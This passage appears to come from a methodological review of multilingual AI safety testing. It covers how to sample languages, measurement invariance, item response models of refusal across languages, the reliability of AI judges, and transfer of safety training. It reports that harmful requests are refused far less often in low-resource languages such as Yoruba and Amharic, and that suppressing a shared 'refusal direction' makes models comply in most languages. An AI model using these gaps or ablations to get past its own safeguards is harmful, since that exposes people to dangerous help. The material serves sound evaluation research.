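Grammar could still matter indirectly, for instance because tokenizers split the long words of some languages into many pieces. Ploeger and colleagues' algorithms work with any measure of distance, so a tester could use one that includes the amount of text in each language. But if the main concern is that low-resource languages will be missing, it's simpler to reserve places for them.

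### Stratified sampling and its empty cells

In stratified sampling, testers divide the frame into groups called strata and draw languages at random within each one. This guarantees that every stratum is represented, which a random draw from the whole frame does not. Tier, script and family are the obvious ways to divide languages, and an ambitious team might want to test every combination of the three.

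There are far too many combinations of resource class, language family and script for each to contain a language. Joshi and colleagues' six resource classes, the 215 families in a standard classification that Miestamo and colleagues use, and just five groups of scripts make 6,450 combinations for about 2,485 classified languages. Even if no two languages shared a combination, more than 60% of the combinations would be empty. The shortage is worse in the three highest resource classes, where about 53 languages could fill at most 8% of the 645 combinations of class and family.

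Many of the occupied cells contain very few languages. Basque has no known relatives, so its family occupies only one cell, while the Niger-Congo family has more than 1,000 languages. Testing the only language in a cell can show what the model does in that language, but not how much results vary among similar ones.

Tier and script are also hard to separate. Khmer is low-resource, and no high-resource language uses its script, so a tester who finds weak refusal in Khmer can't tell whether the script or the shortage of text is responsible. Testing more Khmer prompts would not help. Testers can compare tiers without changing the script only in scripts that languages in several tiers share, such as Latin, Cyrillic and Arabic.

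Testers can also compare languages that are in the same resource tier but use different scripts. Among three low-resource languages, Qwen refused harmful requests about as often in Sinhala, which has its own script, as in Yoruba, which uses the Latin script, but far less often in Amharic, which uses the Ethiopic script. A language with its own script therefore doesn't always have a much lower refusal rate than others in its tier, although three languages are too few to conclude more. Testers can make a closer comparison with a language that people write in two scripts, such as Serbian, though the model's training data may include more text in one script than in the other.

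A practical solution is to stratify languages by tier and a few broad groups of scripts, and to limit the number from any one family. Ploeger and colleagues removed differences in script from their translation test by using only languages in Latin script, but they acknowledge that the results are therefore less informative about languages in other scripts.

### Dividing the tests between strata

Strata differ in size and in how much their languages vary. If refusal is nearly the same in every high-resource language, testing many of them is wasteful. The statistician Jerzy Neyman's formula gives stratum $h$ this many of the $n$ languages in the sample:

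$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_k N_k S_k}$$

$N_h$ is the number of languages in the stratum, and $S_h$ is the standard deviation of their compliance rates, which measures how far the rates typically lie from the stratum's average. The formula makes the estimate of the unweighted mean as precise as possible for a given number of tested languages.

In this invented example, a sampling frame has 150 languages and a team can test 20 of them. The last three columns show how many languages each method would select.

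| Stratum | Languages | Standard deviation (points) | Equal | Proportional | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High tier | 20 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium tier | 30 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Low tier | 100 | 25 | 6 | 13 | 17 |
| Standard error of the mean (points) | | | 6.6 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The low tier accounts for 2,500 of the total $N_h S_h$ of 2,900, so it gets 17 of the 20 places. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is then 4.0 points, compared with 6.6 if the places are split about equally among the strata. A team can't estimate how much a stratum varies if it tests only one language there, so it would do better to test at least two in each. Here that leaves 16 places for the low tier and raises the standard error only to 4.1.

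The best way to divide the test languages among the tiers depends on what is being estimated. For a speaker-weighted mean, the formula uses each tier's share of speakers instead of its number of languages. If the three tiers had 90%, 9% and 1% of speakers, spread evenly within each tier, the formula would give them 16, 3 and 1 languages. A benchmark with mostly large languages may therefore be sensible for estimating the average speaker's risk but poor for estimating the rate in an average language.

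An extended version of the formula also accounts for cost. If testing a low-tier language costs four times as much because the team has to hire translators, the formula halves that tier's weight in the allocation. The standard deviations have to come from earlier tests or informed guesses. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the team weights each tier's average by the tier's true size.

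Skipping that last step can make the estimate less accurate than a poor allocation would. If compliance averaged 5%, 15% and 50% in the three tiers, the true mean over the 150 languages would be 37%. A plain average over the equal sample would be 22%, because the low tier has two thirds of the languages but less than a third of the sample.

### The same language in different tiers

All of this depends on agreement about which tier each language is in. Korean would count as high-resource by Joshi and colleagues' classes but medium-resource by its share of Common Crawl, so two studies could report different averages for "medium-resource languages" even if the model behaved identically in both.

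Some definitions of "low-resource" use measures other than text. Wang and colleagues rank languages by how many structural features linguists have documented, and call the bottom third low-resource and the top third high-resource. This works for predicting missing features, which is their purpose, but it can give odd results for a safety test.

Tariana, an Arawakan language from northwest Brazil, is an example. MaxSum selected it as the best addition to three of the five benchmarks that Ploeger and colleagues examined. They exclude poorly documented languages, so Grambank must have values for at least 146 of its 195 features for Tariana. The average language in URIEL+ has about 104 values from all databases combined. Tariana would therefore probably be medium- or high-resource by Wang and colleagues' definition, although a ranking by amount of text would surely put it near the bottom.

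Testers should choose a definition of the tiers before they see any results, and publish each language's tier along with the figure it is based on. Readers can then regroup the languages and see whether the conclusions change.

### The Frontier Model Forum's coverage tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of July 2026 has its own tiers, which group languages by how thoroughly evaluators should cover them, not by how much text they have. The top tier would get "full capability", which seems to mean the ability to run the whole set of evaluations. Its languages would be chosen for their number of speakers, the presence of people likely to cause harm, diversity of family and script, and the availability of resources. The second tier would get basic capability. The third, for low-resource languages, would get a minimum safety floor and funding for targeted research.

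The Forum also wants coverage to reflect regional threats and the likelihood that adversaries will exploit weak safeguards, and it asks evaluators to document the trade-offs they make. These priorities are reasonable for the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks the brief addresses. Evaluating these risks in a new language requires native fluency and technical expertise, and few people have both.

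The proposal is incomplete as a sampling plan. The Forum names no languages, gives no numerical cut-offs and doesn't say how many languages each tier should contain or what the safety floor would require. Two developers could follow it and test almost entirely different sets. Its criteria can also conflict, because low-resource status counts as a reason to cover a language, but a lack of resources makes full evaluation less likely.

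The bigger problem for generalization is that the most thorough tests would go to languages that evaluators chose partly because they have plenty of data. Refusal was highest in such languages in Aziz and colleagues' tests, so good results there would be weak evidence about the third tier. A developer could improve the plan by drawing a few third-tier languages at random and giving them the full evaluation. This would take more work than a minimum check, but it would show how far results from the top tier apply to other languages.

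### A sample of 20 languages

The following design is for a team that wants to estimate average compliance and compare tiers. It separates the tiers at 1% and 0.1% of Common Crawl, and its frame is the languages that Google Translate supports and for which the team can find speakers to check translations and answers. Of the 20 languages tested, 12 come from the low tier and four from each of the other two. In the invented frame of 150 languages, the standard error would be 4.6 points, slightly worse than the 4.0 under Neyman allocation, but the team would have four languages in each of the other tiers to compare.

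| Stratum | Places | Languages and families | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High tier | 4 | English, Russian (Indo-European); Mandarin (Sino-Tibetan); Japanese (Japonic) | Europe, East Asia |
| Medium tier | 4 | Arabic (Afro-Asiatic); Finnish (Uralic); Hindi (Indo-European); Korean (Koreanic) | Middle East and North Africa, Europe, South and East Asia |
| Low tier, Latin script | 6 | Swahili, Yoruba (Niger-Congo); Guarani (Tupian); Malagasy (Austronesian); Quechua (Quechuan); Haitian Creole (a creole) | Africa, South America, Caribbean |
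| Low tier, Cyrillic or Arabic script | 2 | Kyrgyz (Turkic); Pashto (Indo-European) | Central and South Asia |
| Low tier, other scripts | 4 | Amharic (Afro-Asiatic); Georgian (Kartvelian); Khmer (Austroasiatic); Tamil (Dravidian) | East Africa, Caucasus, Southeast and South Asia |

The table gives families and regions because Miestamo and Sinnemäki consider this the minimum researchers should publish, even when they study every language they can find. The languages here are one possible selection. A team would always include English as the reference, but should draw the others at random from the eligible languages in each stratum, with no more than four from one family. One place goes to a creole because samples based on family trees often leave creoles out.

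The team can compare tiers within the same script by comparing Kyrgyz with Russian (Cyrillic script), Pashto with Arabic (Arabic script), and the six low-tier languages in Latin script with English and Finnish. A comparison between two languages is weak evidence, but a consistent gap across all three scripts would suggest that script alone does not explain the difference between tiers.

The sample can represent other written languages in the same strata and sampling frame. The high tier would include German and French, the medium tier Hebrew, and the low-tier groups Zulu, Tajik and Sinhala. If the team draws the languages at random, it can use the results to estimate each tier's average, though the low-tier estimate will be uncertain because results there vary so much. These averages are a poor guide to any particular language, as Qwen's results in Amharic showed.

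Ploeger and colleagues found that coverage of grammatical features levels off at about 20 languages, but 20 may not be enough to find every kind of safety failure. The sample has languages from 14 families and leaves out about 200 others. It has no Indigenous languages of Australia, New Guinea or North America. It also omits sign languages, regional dialects, Hindi in Latin letters and the mixing of languages within a sentence.

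The largest group left out is the languages with almost no text. Any list of candidate languages that depends on machine translation excludes most of those in Joshi and colleagues' lowest class. To learn anything about a model's safety in Warlpiri or Tariana, a team would first need to find speakers willing to write the requests and judge the answers.

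## Whether a score means the same in every language

Better sampling helps little if a refusal rate of 80% reflects more safety in Swahili than in Korean. Psychologists have the same problem when they use one questionnaire in several countries. If people in one country score higher on a test of anxiety, they may be more anxious, or the translated questions may be easier to agree with. Measurement invariance rules out the second explanation. It holds when the same score reflects the same underlying level in every group, and in a safety test the groups are languages.

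### Three levels of invariance

In the usual statistical model, the score on each test item depends on an underlying quantity that nobody can observe directly. Leaving out random error, the score on item $i$ in language $L$ is

$$x_{iL} = \nu_{iL} + \lambda_{iL}\,\eta$$

The underlying quantity, such as a model's safety, is $\eta$ (eta). The loading $\lambda_{iL}$ (lambda) is how much the score rises with each unit of $\eta$, and the intercept $\nu_{iL}$ (nu) is the score when $\eta$ is zero.

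Configural invariance requires the same items to depend on the same quantity in every language. It may fail in Yoruba, where Qwen's refusals depended so little on harm that counting them measured something other than safety. When configural invariance holds, researchers can use the same concept in each language, but they can't yet compare numbers across languages.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a unit of safety is the same size in every language. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. Celsius and Kelvin, for example, have metric invariance without scalar invariance. Their degrees are the same size but their zero points differ, so a rise of 10 degrees means the same on both, while a reading of 300 does not. Celsius and Fahrenheit have neither, because even a rise of 10 degrees is a different amount on each.

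With metric invariance, a developer can compare how much a round of safety training helped in Thai and in Korean. The claim that a model is less safe in Thai than in Korean compares levels, so it needs scalar invariance. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Student Notebook*, researchers need scalar invariance to be confident that a difference between group averages doesn't come from the scale itself. Most published multilingual safety results compare levels, including the finding by Aziz and colleagues that refusal falls from the high tier to the low one.

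### Biased items and anchors

Just a few items can break scalar invariance. In a safety test, an item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if models of equal underlying safety comply with the request more often in one language than in another. The definition requires equal safety because a model that complies slightly more often in Thai than in English on every request may really be less safe in Thai. If the model instead behaves the same on nine requests out of ten and complies far more often on the tenth, the more likely explanation is a problem with that request, such as a bad translation.

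To find items that behave differently across languages, researchers start with anchor items, which they assume behave the same way in every language. The anchors put all the languages on one scale, and researchers then check the other items against it. The method is partly circular, because choosing good anchors requires some idea of which items are unbiased.

Anchors also can't reveal a bias that affects every item equally. If translation into Thai made every harmful request sound a little more innocent, the anchors would shift along with the other items, and the results would look the same as if the models were less safe in Thai.

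In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) measured how much the properties of test items change in translation. They gave mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 models, and general-knowledge questions in seven languages to 103. They estimated each item's difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Discrimination corresponds to the loading in the equation above.

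The researchers then measured how similarly the items ranked across languages, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For the mathematics problems, agreement was 0.53 on difficulty and only 0.19 on discrimination. The discrimination estimates were stable within each language when they split the models in half, so noise doesn't explain the low figure. Difficulty was also more consistent for scientific and medical questions than for other subjects. None of these items tested safety, but harmful requests often involve slang, law and custom, so they are unlikely to be more stable across languages than arithmetic.

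### A formula for model, language and prompt

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to safety in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They used MultiJail, which has 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, they sent every request ten times to each of 61 model configurations, which gave 1.9 million responses. The configurations came from 16 models in the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, each run at up to four settings for how randomly it chooses words. Most were small or cheap models that their developers have since replaced, and the budget did not cover openly available models.

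GPT-5.2 scored each response from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (clear refusal). Zhang and colleagues counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe. They then fitted an item response model, which gives the probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

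The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The six parameters are:

- $\theta_j$ (theta), the model's ability, meaning its basic tendency to respond safely
- $\delta_{jL}$ (delta), how much safer or less safe this particular model is in language $L$
- $\beta_i$ (beta), how hard the prompt is to refuse in English
- $\gamma_L$ (gamma), the extra difficulty that all prompts share in language $L$
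- $\tau_{iL}$ (tau), the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, which is its DIF
- $\alpha_i$ (alpha), the prompt's discrimination

English is the reference language, so $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero there. Suppose a model has an ability of 2, and a prompt has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.

| Case | Ability minus difficulty | Probability of a safe response |
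|---|---|---|
| English | 2 − 0 = 2 | 88% |
| Another language, with a language effect of 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 73% |
| The same language, with a further item effect of 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 27% |

The model's ability is 2 in all three rows. A tester who saw only the 27% might conclude that the model's safety had collapsed in this language, even though most of the drop came from one prompt. If the discrimination were 2, the three probabilities would be 98%, 88% and 12%, because a more discriminating prompt magnifies the effect of any difference between ability and difficulty.

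### Why the effects are hard to separate

If we add 1 to the language effect for Swahili and subtract 1 from every Swahili item effect, the sum $\gamma_L + \tau_{iL}$ stays the same for every prompt, and so does every predicted probability. No amount of data can show which version is right. Adding 1 to both the language effect and every model's $\delta$ for Swahili also leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore can't distinguish between Swahili being a harder language and all these models being less safe in Swahili.

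Zhang and colleagues use two assumptions to separate the language effect from the item effects. The first is that 40 prompts, called anchors, have item effects very close to zero. To choose the anchors, they discarded prompts that were almost always or almost never refused, since these carry little information. For the rest, they calculated a standard DIF statistic comparing English with each other language, and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest averages. The second assumption is a horseshoe prior, which pulls most of the other item effects towards zero but allows a few to be large. If all prompts in a language are harder by the same amount, the model then treats the shift as a language effect.

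This largely stops the two estimates from mirroring each other. The correlation between the language effects and the average item effects was 0.08 in size, compared with 0.94 when the researchers used anchors from a traditional selection method. The low correlation shows that the assumptions produce a clear division, but doesn't prove that the division is correct. Neither assumption helps divide a shift between the language and the models.

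The anchors are only relatively unbiased. When Zhang and colleagues used a traditional method to look for filtered prompts that behaved the same in all ten languages, they found none. They describe their own method as a heuristic and tested it on simulated data in which they knew which prompts were biased. With half the prompts biased, 4% of the chosen anchors were biased if the bias ran equally in both directions, and 60% if it all ran in one direction, which is worse than choosing at random. The second case is a worry for safety tests because a careless translator is more likely to lose a request's harmful meaning than to add one. In a simulation based on item effects they had estimated from the real data, up to 27% of the anchors were biased, but those estimates depended on the original anchors.

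The formula also gives each prompt a single discrimination for all languages, which assumes metric invariance. Dhar and colleagues' results make this doubtful, and so does one of the checks by Zhang and colleagues. They looked for prompts on which the gap between English and another language changes with the model's ability, as it would if discrimination differed between languages. On average, anchors failed this check in three of the nine languages, and candidates not chosen as anchors failed in 5.6. A failure doesn't show how large the difference is, and with this many responses the check may detect even small differences. Model rankings barely changed when the researchers gave all prompts equal discrimination, so the problem probably matters more for individual item effects than for the overall ranking.

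### Models that were least safe in English

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations were less safe in English than in any other language tested. If chance determined the least safe language, it would have been English for about six configurations. The 22 included all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with earlier research.

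The gap was large for Grok, which complied with 22.0% of the harmful requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Its versions without step-by-step reasoning complied with 35.4% and 18.8%. Grok might have refused more in Bengali because it hadn't understood the requests, so the researchers checked its responses for signs of this in English and three low-resource languages. About 2% of the responses showed such signs, and excluding those responses changed the compliance rates by less than one percentage point.

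Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so the count of 22 makes the result look broader than it is. With one configuration per model, six of 16 models, from three developers, did worst in English. The result also held only partly on another test set, XSafety. There, 22 configurations again did worst in English, this time out of 53, but they included eight GPT configurations that were not in the first group and excluded eight Grok configurations that were. It therefore seems more certain that the pattern exists than which models have it.

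Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause inside the models, but their result rules out the common assumption that the English score is the best case and every other language will be somewhat worse. Testers also can't assume that one developer's pattern applies to another's models. Aziz and colleagues found a steep decline in low-resource languages in three small open models, while Grok was safer in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than in English.

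A tester should also send each request more than once in low-resource languages. The models gave both safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt more often in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in other languages, so a single response is a less reliable guide there.

### What the item effects were made of

Some prompts were much harder to refuse in one language than their English versions would predict. In Javanese, the item effect was larger than the overall language effect for 44% of the prompts outside the anchor set. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages.

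Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in item effects. The researchers scored the translations with four automatic measures and had native speakers rate all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts. The correlation with item effects was about −0.10 for the automatic measures and −0.01 for the human ratings.

Most of the translations were good, so their quality couldn't explain much of the overall variation, but a bad translation could still ruin an individual item. The native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable faults in another 66. Six of the 50 largest item effects involved serious mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bengali, a question about starting a car without its key became one about warming the car.

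That one question accounts for seven of the 15 largest item effects, each in a different language, and it may have distorted a broader finding. Zhang and colleagues report that large item effects were concentrated in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Theft had the highest average, 4.0, among the 100 largest effects. Without those seven results, the theft average falls to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination, which they give as an example of an abstract harm with small effects. The average for weapons, 2.7, is still higher than the average for discrimination.

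Cultural differences may explain some of the rest. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and very large item effects, and found that 12 contained an idea that was foreign to their culture or sounded less threatening in it. Several referred to American institutions. Some prompts were not clearly harmful even in English. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as mostly or entirely harmless on their face, although MultiJail presents them all as harmful. A model that answers such a prompt gets a lower safety score without having done anything dangerous.

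### Predicting a language held out of the data

To test whether their model could predict responses in a new language, Zhang and colleagues removed all the responses in one language, fitted the model to the other nine and predicted the missing responses. They repeated this for the other languages. The AUC (area under the curve) averaged 0.875 and ranged from 0.765 to 0.910.

AUC measures how well predictions rank cases. An AUC of 0.875 means that in 87.5% of pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, the safe response had the higher predicted probability of being safe. Random guessing would give 0.5.

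AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. Suppose the model predicts that four requests in a new language have a 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% chance of a safe response. If the first two responses are safe and the last two are unsafe, the AUC is a perfect 1, but the average prediction is 87.5% and only 50% of the responses are safe. If only the first response is safe, the AUC is still 1, but the share of safe responses is 25%.

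The statistical model could reach a high AUC here without any responses from the missing language. It had no data for estimating $\gamma_L$, $\tau_{iL}$ or $\delta_{jL}$, but it could still use its estimates of which AI models were safest and which prompts were hardest. Including item effects did not change the average AUC in this test, although it raised the AUC from 0.887 to 0.939 when the researchers held out responses at random across all ten languages.

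Zhang and colleagues emphasise that predictors based on statistics for each language fell to 0.5, but these had no data for the missing language and so couldn't have done better. A predictor using only each model's average safety in the other languages scored 0.701. They did not include a fairer baseline that also used each prompt's average in the other languages.

The test therefore supports the claim that someone who knows how 61 configurations responded to 315 prompts in nine languages can predict fairly well which of them will fail on which prompts in a tenth language. But to predict whether the compliance rate in that language will be 5% or 50%, they need some measurement in the language or a proxy for safety there.

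### Judges that err more in some languages

Even with perfect translations, scores are not comparable if the judge makes different errors in different languages. Let $c$ be the true compliance rate, $s$ the share of compliant answers that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of refusals that it mistakes for compliance. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = c\,s + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests ($c$) in each of two languages, and the judge mistakes 2% of refusals for compliance ($f$) in both. In the first language the judge recognises 95% of the compliant answers ($s$), so the measured rate is 11.3%. In the second it recognises 70%, so the measured rate is 8.8%. The model looks safer in the second language only because the judge misses more of the compliant answers. A tester who knows $s$ and $f$ for a language can recover the true rate with $c = (\text{measured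 rate} - f)/(s - f)$, but finding $s$ and $f$ requires people who can read that language.

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with two human evaluators on 30 responses in each language. They also compared it with two other AI judges, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 945 responses in each language. The table gives agreement as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

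| Language | Who or what read the responses for the human check | GPT-5.2 and humans | Three AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Evaluators | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Chinese | Native speakers | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Thai | Native speakers | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Bengali | Native speakers | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Italian | Google Translate | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Vietnamese | Google Translate | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Arabic | Google Translate | 1.00 | 0.72 |
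| Korean | Google Translate | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | Google Translate | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Javanese | Google Translate | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The human check is too small to rank the languages. If one rater marks three of 30 responses unsafe and the other marks only two of those three, kappa falls to 0.78. The perfect scores for Arabic, Korean and Swahili are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the evaluators relied on machine translation. Agreement averaged 0.75 in the three languages that native speakers read and 0.91 in the six read through Google Translate. With so few responses, the difference could be chance, or translation may have hidden details that a native speaker would have noticed.

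Agreement between AI judges is weaker evidence than their agreement with people, since the judges may share the same mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which compared 42 AI judges with human labels in eight Indian languages, argues that the two kinds of agreement are not the same. A judge can also give the same verdict in every language and be wrong each time, as *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out.

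Other comparisons of AI judges with people have found larger differences between languages. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), AI judges decided whether a model had complied with or refused a request for misinformation. They usually matched human annotators more than 85% of the time, but did notably worse in Igbo. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a study in which agreement with people was particularly low in Bengali and Odia.

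AI judges can fail in high-resource languages as well as low-resource ones. Government AI safety institutes from several countries, led by Singapore's, tested models with more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the largest gaps between AI judges and human experts were in Telugu and in Japanese, which has more digital text than most languages. The Forum therefore advises validating a judge separately in each language. The institutes' report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), also recommends trying different judges and varying the wording and language of their instructions.

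Changing the AI judge can affect a score as much as changing the language. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, GPT-4o-mini's compliance rate across all ten languages rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, and one Grok configuration's rose from 28.8% to 32.7%. They acknowledge that, despite their checks, AI judges remain biased between languages.

### How much invariance is enough

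Few tests meet the very strict standard of full invariance. Many psychologists accept partial invariance, in which most items work the same way in every group and researchers let the others differ. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) goes further and argues that invariance tests are rarely appropriate for comparing cultures. It recommends that researchers pay more attention to whether a measure relates to other things as theory predicts. For a safety test, that could mean checking whether models with high compliance rates in a language also give its speakers more real help with harmful tasks.

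Partial invariance is enough for some safety claims. In MultiJail, native speakers rated about 4% of the translations they checked as poor or unintelligible. If all of those had given the wrong result, the compliance rate would be wrong by about four percentage points. A few bad items could not explain the 85-point drop in Qwen's refusal rate from English to Amharic.

The same four points are a serious problem when compliance is rare. In Zhang and colleagues' data, all the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek configurations had compliance rates below 7%, so a difference of two or three points between languages could come from the prompts or the judge. As safety training improves and rates fall, comparisons between languages will need better translations and judges than they did when the gaps were large.

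Comparing models within one language requires fewer assumptions, because they are all tested with the same translations and the same judge. Within each language, rankings by compliance rate were close to rankings by estimated ability. When the researchers pooled the languages, 43% of the configurations moved by ten places or more between the two rankings. Even within one language, a bad translation can favour one model over another, and a judge may be lenient towards models from its own developer.

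Partial invariance doesn't help with a language that nobody has tested. Researchers can set aside the items that work differently in Swahili only because they have Swahili responses. For a new language, native speakers can check the prompts and a sample of the judge's verdicts before a full test. That would catch many faulty items, but not those that work differently even when translated perfectly.

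## Evidence that safety training carries over

If safety training in English changed a model's behaviour in every language, a developer could infer a lot about untested languages from a few tested ones. Several experiments partly support the claim that the effects of English safety training carry over to other languages. How far they support it depends on which languages the safety training left out and how much of those languages the model had learned in pretraining.

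### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Some of the earliest strong evidence for transfer concerns toxic text rather than refusals. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the non-toxic continuation more likely relative to the toxic one. The models received no toxicity training in any other language.

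The researchers then gave the models about 1,000 toxic openings in each of 17 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Indonesian and Korean. Each model continued every opening 25 times, and an automatic scorer, Perspective API, rated the continuations. The toxicity probability is the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, it averaged 46.8% before training and 3.9% afterwards. For the other five models, it fell from between 45.6% and 64.2% to between 6.3% and 23.2%.

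The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted under 2% of those models' parameters but all the parameters of the two smallest models. When they trained one small model both ways, it was more toxic after they adjusted only a small share of its parameters than after they adjusted all of them.

Li and colleagues also looked for the cause inside mGPT and found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that were active when the model wrote toxic text. Several of these promoted words for the same idea in many languages. The English training made the neurons less active in all 17 languages, and suppressing them directly cut the average toxicity score from 0.175 to 0.032. English training could affect Russian or Spanish because the model used some of the same neurons for all three languages.

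The improvement was largest in Romance and Germanic languages and smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Of the 17 languages, those four had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Across languages, the improvement correlated (0.73) with sentence retrieval, a measure of how well the model matches a sentence to its English translation.

All 17 languages are high- or mid-resource, because Perspective API can't score others. The experiment therefore shows transfer to languages that the model had learned reasonably well, and even among these, the effect was weaker in languages with less text.

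Avoiding toxicity is also a different task from refusing. These models were continuing a passage and could become less toxic by avoiding certain words and themes. A harmful request may contain no offensive words, and to refuse it a model has to decline to answer instead of answering as usual. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which refusal of malicious instructions transferred poorly, even to Chinese.

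### Refusal in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied refusal in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Their dataset, PolyRefuse, consists of English requests and machine translations into 13 other languages. They sent 572 harmful requests per language to the same three models that Aziz and colleagues tested. The responses were translated back into English and classified by WildGuard, a safety classifier. The table gives compliance rates.

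| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Italian | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
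| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

In every language except Yoruba, all three models refused most harmful requests, and Gemma complied with at most 8%. But Llama complied more than ten times as often in Japanese and Korean as in English. Japanese has more text online than Polish or Arabic, so a shortage of text can't fully explain the differences between languages.

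Refusal rates fell sharply in Yoruba in all three models, but the exact figures are uncertain. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen failed to refuse about 74% of the time (74.0% in their table, 74.9% in their text), while the refusal rate reported by Aziz and colleagues for the same model implies 56.5%. The two teams' English figures for Qwen differ by less than one percentage point. The teams used different judges, which may explain some of the gap in Yoruba.

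### A shared refusal direction

Each layer of a model represents a request as a list of numbers, called activations, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A refusal direction is a direction in this space along which harmful and harmless requests differ and which affects whether the model refuses. Earlier research had found such directions mainly with English requests.

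Wang and colleagues asked whether each language has its own refusal direction. When they suppressed the direction identified from English requests, compliance rose substantially in every language. Suppressing directions identified from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect, with compliance near or above 90% in languages where the models had refused reliably. Strengthening the English direction reduced compliance, which fell to zero in most languages for Gemma. The directions from different languages were nearly parallel.

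If a model used separate mechanisms to refuse in Thai and German, interfering with one should not have affected the other. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that refusals in these languages depend on something shared. They are weaker evidence that English training produced it, because the researchers studied finished models. The developers may have trained those models to refuse in several languages, which might also produce a single refusal direction.

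Yoruba was again the exception. Strengthening the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, a much weaker effect than in other languages. A direction identified from Yoruba requests had little effect in most other languages, though it worked somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refused most often in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "safety-aligned languages", meaning those in which the model already refuses reliably. This makes the finding much less useful for predicting an untested language, because only testing can show whether the language belongs to that group. A shared direction also doesn't guarantee refusal. The models separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages than in English, which the researchers consider a key reason refusal fails in those languages.

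They also caution that their results may not extend to languages with extremely limited data. Yoruba has some text online, and Google Translate supports it, so it is not an extreme case.

### Classifiers trained on 2 to 12 languages

A safety classifier can filter a chat model's prompts and responses by labeling each one as harmful or harmless. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes one that NVIDIA built from Llama-3.1-8B, and reports an experiment on how many languages such a classifier needs to be trained on.

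The team trained the classifier on 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 languages and scored it on two test sets. Each test set has 17 languages, and together they cover 20. The score, harmful F1, is out of 100 and combines the share of harmful items the classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Training languages | Test languages not trained on | Score, own test prompts | Score, PolyGuardPrompts |
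|---|---|---|---|
| 2: English, Hindi | 15 of 17 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| 4: adds Arabic, Japanese | 13 of 17 | 84.3 | 78.6 |
| 6: adds Spanish, Chinese | 11 of 17 | 84.8 | 78.7 |
| 9: adds German, French, Thai | 8 of 17 | 85.0 | 79.0 |
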